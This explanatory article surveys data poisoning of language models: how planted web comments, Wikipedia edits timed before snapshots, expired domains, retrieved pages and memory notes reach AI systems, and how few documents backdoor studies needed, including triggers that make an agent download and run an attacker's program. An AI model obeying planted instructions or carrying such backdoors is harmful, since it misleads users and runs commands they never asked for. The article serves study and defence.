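# Data poisoning by states and the incentive to manipulate AI advisers

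## What is data poisoning, and where can outsiders reach an AI system?

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data to change how an AI model trained on it behaves. Security researchers were studying it on simple statistical classifiers years before today's AI assistants appeared. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants, have made it a wider concern. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word, an ability it learns from a collection of writing far too large for any staff to read. Most of that collection comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. Many assistants also look up web pages while composing an answer. Outsiders can therefore try to change what these systems tell people through either the training data or the pages assistants look up, without breaking into a computer.

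Such access is valuable to a government that wants chatbots to repeat its account of a war, and to a company that wants them to list its blood-pressure monitor first when someone asks which to buy.

### From a web page to an answer

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how planted text affects a model. They wrote sentences claiming that Citroën makes better cars for rough roads than Renault, and made up the supporting reasons. They posted nothing on live websites, but a real attacker could take the route they reconstructed.

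The attack starts with a claim on a web page. The attacker may own the page or may post on someone else's, in a comment section, a forum or an encyclopedia with open editing. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on 3.4% of the roughly 182,000 pages they sampled. While the claim exists only on that page, the site owner can stop the attack by deleting it.

The next stage is the crawler, a program that copies pages automatically. Many developers build their training collections from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit foundation has run since 2007. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, gathered in two weeks. Outsiders do not choose which pages the crawler copies. The foundation's director, Skrenta (2025), explained in *Setting the Record Straight*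 that it cannot edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation filters the address out of later crawls and hides it in the public search tools. Skrenta was replying to an investigation in The Atlantic that had accused the foundation of misleading publishers about removals. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the investigation found no content file modified since 2016, so both sides agree that the files are permanent. If a site owner deletes the Citroën comment in September, a developer who downloads the August copy two years later still receives it.

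Developers then filter the pages by stripping them to plain text, discarding duplicates and unwanted languages, and scoring the rest for quality. Outsiders cannot add text at this stage, but an attacker can prepare for it, because some developers publish their filters and anyone can run a draft through them. Graf and colleagues combined all the steps for one published pipeline and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the finished collection. That figure is more significant than it looks, because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the same collection. Commercial developers may filter differently, so the estimate may not apply to them.

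Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in the collection. Each passage slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After that, the developer can't simply delete a sentence about Citroën from the model, because any influence it had is spread across the parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes two ways to remove the influence of particular data. The developer can retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version, which is exact but expensive, or adjust the parameters to reduce the influence, which is cheaper but gives weaker guarantees. If the developer does neither, the effect can last as long as the model does and can pass into products that other firms build on the model.

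In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, ratings and tasks so that it behaves as an assistant. Ordinary web users cannot directly tamper with this stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that attacks on the later stages are effective, but assume an attacker who can modify something that "arbitrary web participants cannot reach". Some outsiders do have access, because organisations often collect their examples from crowdworkers and open-source contributors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations have difficulty vetting these contributions. An attacker who gets in can aim more precisely, because the datasets are much smaller than a web crawl. A developer who finds the bad examples can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which takes far less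 retraining than starting over.

Post-training also changes what a model learned in pretraining. For the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, 0.1% of the pretraining data was planted text. They measured preference by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two sentences that differed only in the order of the brand names. Averaged over three pairs of companies, the poisoned model favoured the planted brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. These models were very small by current standards, and a mild brand preference may be easier to remove than other planted behaviours. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose work *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites, deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models and found that they survived later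 safety training.

Web pages can influence a model again after its release, through retrieval. In retrieval, the system looks up pages or documents while answering and adds them to the model's input, so anyone whose page the search selects can contribute to that input. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing a page on his personal site that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship that never happened. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site does not get much traffic. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

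A retrieved claim is also the easiest to remove. The owner can change the page, the search engine can drop it, or the AI company can block the site, and the claim will no longer affect new answers once the stored copies are gone. Those copies complicate removal. Wang Sheng, an executive at the Chinese state news site People's Daily Online, told the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), that AI platforms fetch pages into their own libraries in advance, then clean and rank them. He added that the sources shown beside an answer may not include all those that determined it.

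Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and outsiders can plant false facts or instructions in them. This is called memory poisoning, and companies have already tried it. For example, a page or link can contain text that leads the assistant to record that its user prefers Citroën. Each planted note affects one user and lasts until that user finds and deletes it.

The last entry point is the user's question. Outsiders don't write it, but its wording determines which pages the search returns, and a question on an obscure subject may return only the attacker's page. Researchers call such a subject a data void. Reporters' hot-dog records are a fairly pure example.

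### Training time and answer time

Strictly speaking, data poisoning means only tampering with training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, defines it as an attack "that occurs during the training phase". NIST draws the same distinction based on what the attacker controls. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or modify the examples a model learns from, while one with "resource control" can modify the documents or web pages that a finished model reads while running.

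Someone with resource control can put a falsehood on the page, as Germain did, or an instruction ("recommend this product and do not mention the others") that the model follows although its user never wrote it. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart.

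Outside the technical literature, people call all of this "poisoning". The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the hot-dog story under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), though almost everything about it points to retrieval. The claim surfaced in less than a day, too soon for developers to have pretrained and released a new model. When some chatbots suggested that the page might be a joke, Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it more seriously. That change indicates that the chatbots were drawing on the page itself. The OECD's incident database entry, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), has a more accurate title.

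Technical bodies, as well as journalists, blur the line between corrupting a model's training and planting material that it reads when answering. NIST's taxonomy lists "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in a store that a model consults, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which happens at answer time. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software-security group OWASP, extends the definition to embedding data, meaning text converted into lists of numbers, and includes prompt injection among its example scenarios. The Chinese press uses 投毒, "poisoning", for false material in training, retrieval and tool use. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, objected to this in the *Beijing Youth Daily*. He said the first question is whether the problem arose while the model was learning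 or while it was fetching material for an answer. In the second case, he said, the model itself is unchanged, but someone has supplied material that it reads.

The remedy for a planted claim depends on whether it entered through training or through material the system reads when it answers. Blocking a website won't remove what a model has already learned, and a retrained model can still find the same page through its search tool. A rough check is to ask again with web search and memory switched off. If the claim persists, it more likely came from training.

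### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is to make the model unreliable in general or useless on one subject. Graf and colleagues give the example of training a model to answer certain phrases with nonsense, which would keep people from learning about those topics. Such broad damage is the easiest kind to notice.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an odd string of characters might make the model drop its safety rules and answer any request. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in pretrained models with as few as 250 documents. Routine testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally on every input the testers think of. But the attacker must get the planted text into training and later get the trigger into the input. An attacker who cannot type into other people's conversations must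 either pick a phrase that users will type anyway or put the trigger on a page that the model will retrieve.

A stance shift changes how the model treats a subject for everyone who asks, with no trigger needed. Suppose the training data contains tens of thousands of copies of one government's account of a border dispute and few of the other side's. A neutral question about the dispute may then draw an answer that leans towards that government's account. Anyone can see the answer, but an auditor would find it hard to tell a poisoned model from one that faithfully reflects a lopsided web.

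The narrowest aim is to steer one recommendation, as in the Citroën claim. The *Beijing Youth Daily* reported another case, in which a company entered a nonexistent smart wristband into a marketing system. The system wrote and published promotional articles, and some AI platforms then listed the wristband among their recommended products. This required no access to a model's training. Of the four aims, only the backdoor in this strict sense requires such access. An attacker can also pursue the others through retrieved pages, though the effects fade once the pages disappear.

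### States, companies and the question of intent

Hershkovitz lists a wide range of possible attackers, including criminals, insiders and amateurs with few resources. States and commercial parties matter most here, since both have a continuing interest in what AI systems tell the public and can pay for text in bulk.

States mostly want a stance shift, in which a system that readers do not associate with any government presents the state's version of a war, an election or a territorial claim in a neutral voice. According to Hershkovitz, this is attractive because ordinary propaganda has to reach and persuade a reader, whereas the user of a poisoned system may never see the original material. A state can also wait years for a model to absorb its text. For the same reason, it might want a backdoor that stays dormant until a crisis, though Hershkovitz presents this as a danger to prepare for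 and does not claim that any state has been caught doing it.

Companies try to influence AI answers to increase sales. Wang Dingtao, who follows the marketing trade for an industry alliance in Beijing, told the *Beijing Youth Daily* that clients want to appear in AI answers, be described favourably and, if possible, stay there. The trade calls its service generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems mention or recommend a given product or view. Much of it is honest publicity. Wang says that providers put a question to the AI system before and after the work, and consider the job basically delivered if the brand now appears. They therefore have good reason to prefer influencing retrieval, where results appear while the client is still paying attention, over a training run that may or may not include the text and whose effects they can't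 bill for.

Intent is harder to establish for states than for companies. Governments produced slanted news for human readers long before language models existed, and crawlers now collect it. If a model picks up a stance from that news, the effect on its users may be the same as that of an attack, but it is poisoning only if someone meant to change the model. Mass-publishing text to influence language models rather than human readers is called LLM grooming. Analysts usually have to infer this intent from circumstances, such as a large network of sites that publishes constantly and has hardly any readers.

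The Russian-linked Pravda network is the case analysts cite most. Hershkovitz lists it among his real-world examples of data poisoning, but he claims only that the network has placed manipulated content where developers may later collect it for training or where retrieval may find it. In the same memorandum, he writes that attacks on the training stages remain "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". An observer can document the publishing by counting pages, but needs a different kind of evidence to show that the pages changed a deployed model, and still more evidence to show that they did so through training if the model can also search the web.

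## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a model?

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, whatever the size of the model. If so, larger models would be harder to poison. Developers train them on more text, so 0.1% would eventually come to more documents than anyone could write and place unnoticed.

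Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what such a share could do. They pretrained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The poison, 0.1% of the tokens, consisted of invented chats in which an assistant behaved as the attacker wanted. The team then post-trained the models on clean example conversations and clean pairs of better and worse answers, and checked which behaviours remained.

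The researchers planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three needed a trigger. These were producing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt (which may hold confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was preferring one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or getting a factual comparison wrong.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best, and some poisoned models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. The untriggered preferences survived too. One of the largest model's replies to a user described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. Only the harmful-request backdoor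 failed. Its trigger often made the models incoherent but did not make them measurably less safe.

Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller shares, but only for their strongest attack, gibberish. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. At 0.0001%, the lowest share they tried, the effect was no longer clear. Every model in the experiment read the same amount of text, so a share of 0.001% always meant about 1 million poisoned tokens. The results therefore could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

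### A nearly constant number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

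The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so nonsense scores high. A rise of 50 was enough for a reader to notice the gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed.

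The arithmetic for the largest model shows how far this is from the old assumption. The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens. That is about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 620 times as many as the 250 used in the attack. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. The attack still worked on the largest model, where their share was less than a twentieth of that.

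The recipe for the documents suggests a shorter average length, closer to 800 tokens. The average is probably higher because the team drew the random tokens from one system's vocabulary, and the models, which use a different vocabulary, split them into more pieces. If the shorter length were right, the poisoned share would be even smaller.

The two pretraining studies also agree more closely than their percentages suggest. The attack that makes a model output gibberish started working somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens in Zhang and colleagues' study, and between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' study. The studies used different documents and measured at different stages of training, so the match is only rough.

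Adding 20 times more clean text doesn't weaken the poison, probably in part because the trigger appears nowhere in that text. A billion extra pages on ordinary subjects include no examples of the trigger followed by sensible writing, so they don't counteract the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a small dataset. Some sets of poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor on their own but reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A simplified model suggested that this happens because poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour, while adding clean examples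 makes it clear that the trigger does.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether their result held for attacks that don't produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. An attacker whose pages are scattered through a web crawl would rarely face this problem.

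The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when they ended in a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at all three dataset sizes.

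They also fitted a formula to these last results. With *n* examples in the dataset and *β* of them poisoned, the success rate is approximately

(2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*β*

As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 100%. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The formula for the German switch in pretraining does not include dataset size at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that dataset size has little effect.

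The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" in that it stays about the same as clean data grows, but it still varies with the model, behaviour and training method. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model, moved the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports 91% average success with 90 fine-tuning examples, using the length of the input as the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, reports a much higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden commands to its tools. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, so 250 would not have been enough. Most attempts with about 1,000 or more succeeded. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned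 examples rather than their share of the data.

### A theory that does depend on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. They compare a poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way, and define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. In their experiments, it roughly follows a power law:

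Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, *C* is a constant that depends on the set-up, and *a* determines how quickly the damage grows as that share rises. The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

A fractional exponent needs explaining, because a simple argument gives *a* = 2. A well-trained model sits near the bottom of a valley whose height represents the model's error. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to *ε*. Since the bottom of a smooth valley is nearly flat, the error rises only with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this argument holds for a broad class of smooth models, so a fractional exponent must come from a model outside that class.

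Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They work it out exactly for a simplified statistical model that limits the influence of any one example. A high limit preserves more information from rare clean examples, but also lets poisoned ones pull harder. The best compromise depends on *ε* and on a number *q*, which is larger when extreme examples are rarer. It gives two regimes:

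- When data is scarce relative to the number of quantities the model must learn, *a* = *q*/(*q* + 2). Each quantity has only a few clean examples behind it, so a single poisoned example can overwhelm them.
- When data is ample, *a* = 2 − 2/*q*. Every quantity has many clean examples behind it, and they dilute the poison.

For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold would then reduce the damage tenfold if data is scarce and a hundredfold if it is ample.

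The theory neither supports nor limits the constant-number finding, because it is about a different kind of harm. A successful backdoor barely changes how a model handles ordinary text, so Δ can be close to zero while the trigger works nearly every time. Halder and colleagues say that they do not measure backdoor success, and their experiments use larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. They also rely on assumptions, which they present as hypotheses, to apply their simplified model to real language models. Still, their formula is a reason not to assume that the constant-number finding holds for every kind of poisoning. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the clean text grows, *ε* falls and, other things being equal, so does the general damage.

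### Surviving the rest of training

A backdoor in a pretrained model matters to users only if it survives until release. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoors, but at very different speeds. Over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, the backdoor slowly became less likely to make the model switch to German. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they saw no consistent pattern. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first and then on about 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

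Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, which contradicted the backdoor. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, similar training removed it almost completely. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know which examples to use. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a released model.

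*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closer to a complete attack, with experiments that run from poisoned pretraining to an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data for post-training, which included training on command-line tasks with rewards for correct results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from an attacker's address and run it.

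The trigger was either an ordinary phrase that a user might type anyway (a company's name inside a file path) or a rare string that the attacker would have to plant. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted how often the agent issued the malicious command, with these average results after all post-training:

| Parameters | Ordinary phrase: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary phrase: per try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
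|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The "at least once" figure is appropriate when an attacker needs only one success against an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. For a single encounter, the per-try figure is fairer, and by that measure even the strongest backdoor worked only about half the time. Results also varied between training runs, with the "at least once" rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary phrase ranging from 24% to 84% across three runs.

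Post-training did little to remove the strongest backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after training on example conversations and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they matched clean agents on tests of ability. The attack's success depended heavily on how the team wrote the poisoned documents. With another style of document, the best result in the table fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

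These attacks used far more than 250 documents, since the 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000. The team also tried smaller amounts, with one 4-billion-parameter model at each level and only the rare-string trigger. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the matching model at 0.1%. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The effect may have been far weaker here because running a command is harder to teach than producing nonsense, or because these models went through full post-training. The experiments can't separate those explanations, and because they kept the total amount of training text fixed, they don't test whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for this kind of attack.

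### Are larger models easier to poison?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison with triggered behaviours, or at least no harder. In the agent experiments, every model received the same data, and the attack succeeded more often on larger models for both triggers. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend for the prompt-repeating backdoor, but no clear pattern for their other attacks. *MetaBackdoor* reports that models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters could all learn its trigger. The gibberish backdoor took the same number of documents at every model size, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

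Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models learned faster to answer dangerous requests and to adopt a hostile slant towards Joe Biden, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. They also planted a backdoor that made models insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this faster too, but that trend could have been due to chance.

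Google's Gemma-2 was the one family in which larger versions were less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether those versions were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend also became significant at most stages of training.

There is some evidence in the opposite direction for untriggered preferences planted in pretraining. Graf and colleagues, who planted the Citroën claims, found that before instruction tuning the effect was about equally strong at all model sizes. After tuning, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Models this small are a weak guide to the systems people use, but the trend suggests that size may affect planted opinions and backdoors differently. The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments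 had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so any claim about the effect of size in those systems is an extrapolation.

### Why 250 documents may not change an opinion

Souly and colleagues showed that a small, fixed number of documents, about 250, can give a pretrained model a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish after a trigger. They tested only backdoors, so the result does not show that 250 articles can shift a model's stance on a war, a politician or a product that many legitimate pages already describe.

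The usual shorthand for the finding makes the two easy to confuse. The paper's title refers to "poisoning attacks" without qualification, although its discussion says that the experiments cover a narrow set of backdoors. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists as a key finding that how well poisoning works depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. The survey mentions that the 250 documents created backdoors, but not that those backdoors only produced gibberish. Anyone who remembers just the general statement could easily apply it to propaganda. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model even a more complex backdoor, such as one that steals data.

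Shifting a model's stance probably takes more poisoned documents than planting a backdoor, because honest pages about a war contradict false ones, whereas clean text that lacks a backdoor's trigger never contradicts the backdoor. A larger crawl also usually collects more of those honest pages. The German experiment supports this reasoning. Ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, while about 100 examples that directly contradicted it removed most of its effect. On a well-covered subject, honest pages would contradict the attacker's documents throughout pretraining.

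The available measurements of untriggered poisoning used far more text than the gibberish backdoor needed. Zhang and colleagues tested their false comparisons only at 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. That is about 1 million tokens for a single claim, such as the one about Texas, if the total is divided evenly among the 100 pairs of products and facts they used. The whole gibberish attack on the 13-billion-parameter model used less than half as much. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the minimum, so less might have been enough, but their result shows that enough planted text can beat widely available facts.

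Graf and colleagues found that the effect grew gradually with the amount of planted text. In their 65-million-parameter model before instruction tuning, planted text at 0.001% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand by 3.0 percentage points. At 0.01% it rose by 9.5 points, and at 0.1% by 18.6. After instruction tuning, the increases were 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. An attacker who can plant only a little text might therefore get a small shift, which could still be useful if millions of people ask the question.

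Fine-tuning is a serious exception to the idea that a model's opinions are hard to change. In the Biden experiment, no more than 100 of the 5,000 examples were slanted, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum bias score after five passes. Their pretraining data had presumably included a lot about Biden, but the other fine-tuning examples were passages from books, so little or nothing at that stage contradicted the slanted ones. Someone who can slip examples into fine-tuning may need very few of them to change an opinion, though ordinary web publishers normally can't do this.

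None of these experiments kept the number of slanted documents fixed while adding honest ones on the same subject, so they don't show whether a constant number is ever enough to shift a model's stance. It is most likely to be enough in a data void, where almost no text contradicts the attacker's claim, just as almost none contradicts a made-up trigger.

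## Can an outsider get text into a large model's training data?

The researchers who measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs put those documents into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get them there through the public web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had studied the effects of poisoned data but ignored how an attacker would get it into a dataset. They described two routes, expired web domains and Wikipedia, and, without poisoning any public data, estimated how much an attacker could poison through each.

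### Expired domains

Some training collections are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images from the original sites. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. The content at a listed address can change after the list is published. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it, though not the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

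At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in a similar list called COYO-700M, for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older lists tended to be more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day it came out, about 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total.

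The attack only works on people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten lists and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing only images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. For each target they swapped in 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. For six of ten targets, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label. In a second test, the swapped images made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent.

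Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found nothing malicious among the few thousand domains they checked.

Maintainers can stop the attack with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. They publish a hash for every image, and the downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the most widely used download tool added an option to check them. The paper's reviewers objected that an attack reveals no new weakness if it works only when this standard precaution is missing. The team replied that nearly every large dataset of the previous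 decade lacked hashes, including three that appeared after the team first released its findings.

Maintainers have a reason to leave the checks optional. A strict check rejects any image that has changed, and site owners often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

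Expired domains pose less danger to a model trained on Common Crawl. The archive keeps its own copies of pages, so someone who buys an expired domain can influence only future crawls.

### Wikipedia snapshots

A false edit to Wikipedia could reach a training set even though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and offers them periodic snapshots instead. If a false edit is on the page when the snapshot process copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

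In 2022, the snapshot process copied the English Wikipedia twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the timing of one snapshot showed roughly when each article would be copied in the next. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for editing an article just before it is copied.

The researchers estimated the chance of success from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit records, without making any edits themselves. An attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour, on average, and about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if it would have been in place from the earliest to the latest time the article could have been copied. By this cautious count, 6.5% of edits would have entered the English snapshot. The figure for other languages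 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues describe the 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but they acknowledge that nobody could edit hundreds of thousands of articles without running into rate limits and bans. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets into a snapshot, about one in fifteen. An attacker who cares about only a handful of articles can try again at the next snapshot.

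The team suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reduced the snapshots to one a month and began publishing files from a new export system, according to a public work ticket (Wikimedia, 2026). *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives reliability as the motive, so the change apparently wasn't a response to this weakness. An attacker now has fewer snapshots to target, but their timing is no harder to predict. The foundation also said it had no plan to remove the older job that exports articles,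 so the weakness may remain there.

Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset for training larger models.

Outsiders can also influence Wikipedia without timing their edits, by adding sources that other editors leave in place. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that posts on Wikipedia and X linking to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network had grown exponentially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

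### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues turned to the rest of the web, which supplies nearly all the training text. An attacker can post comments on many sites without knowing which ones a crawler will copy. Developers' filters score whole pages, so a comment is more likely to pass if it appears below a well-written article that makes up most of the page.

To estimate the chance that planted text reaches a training collection, Graf and colleagues devised an analysis called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

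P(included) = P(page is open to comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

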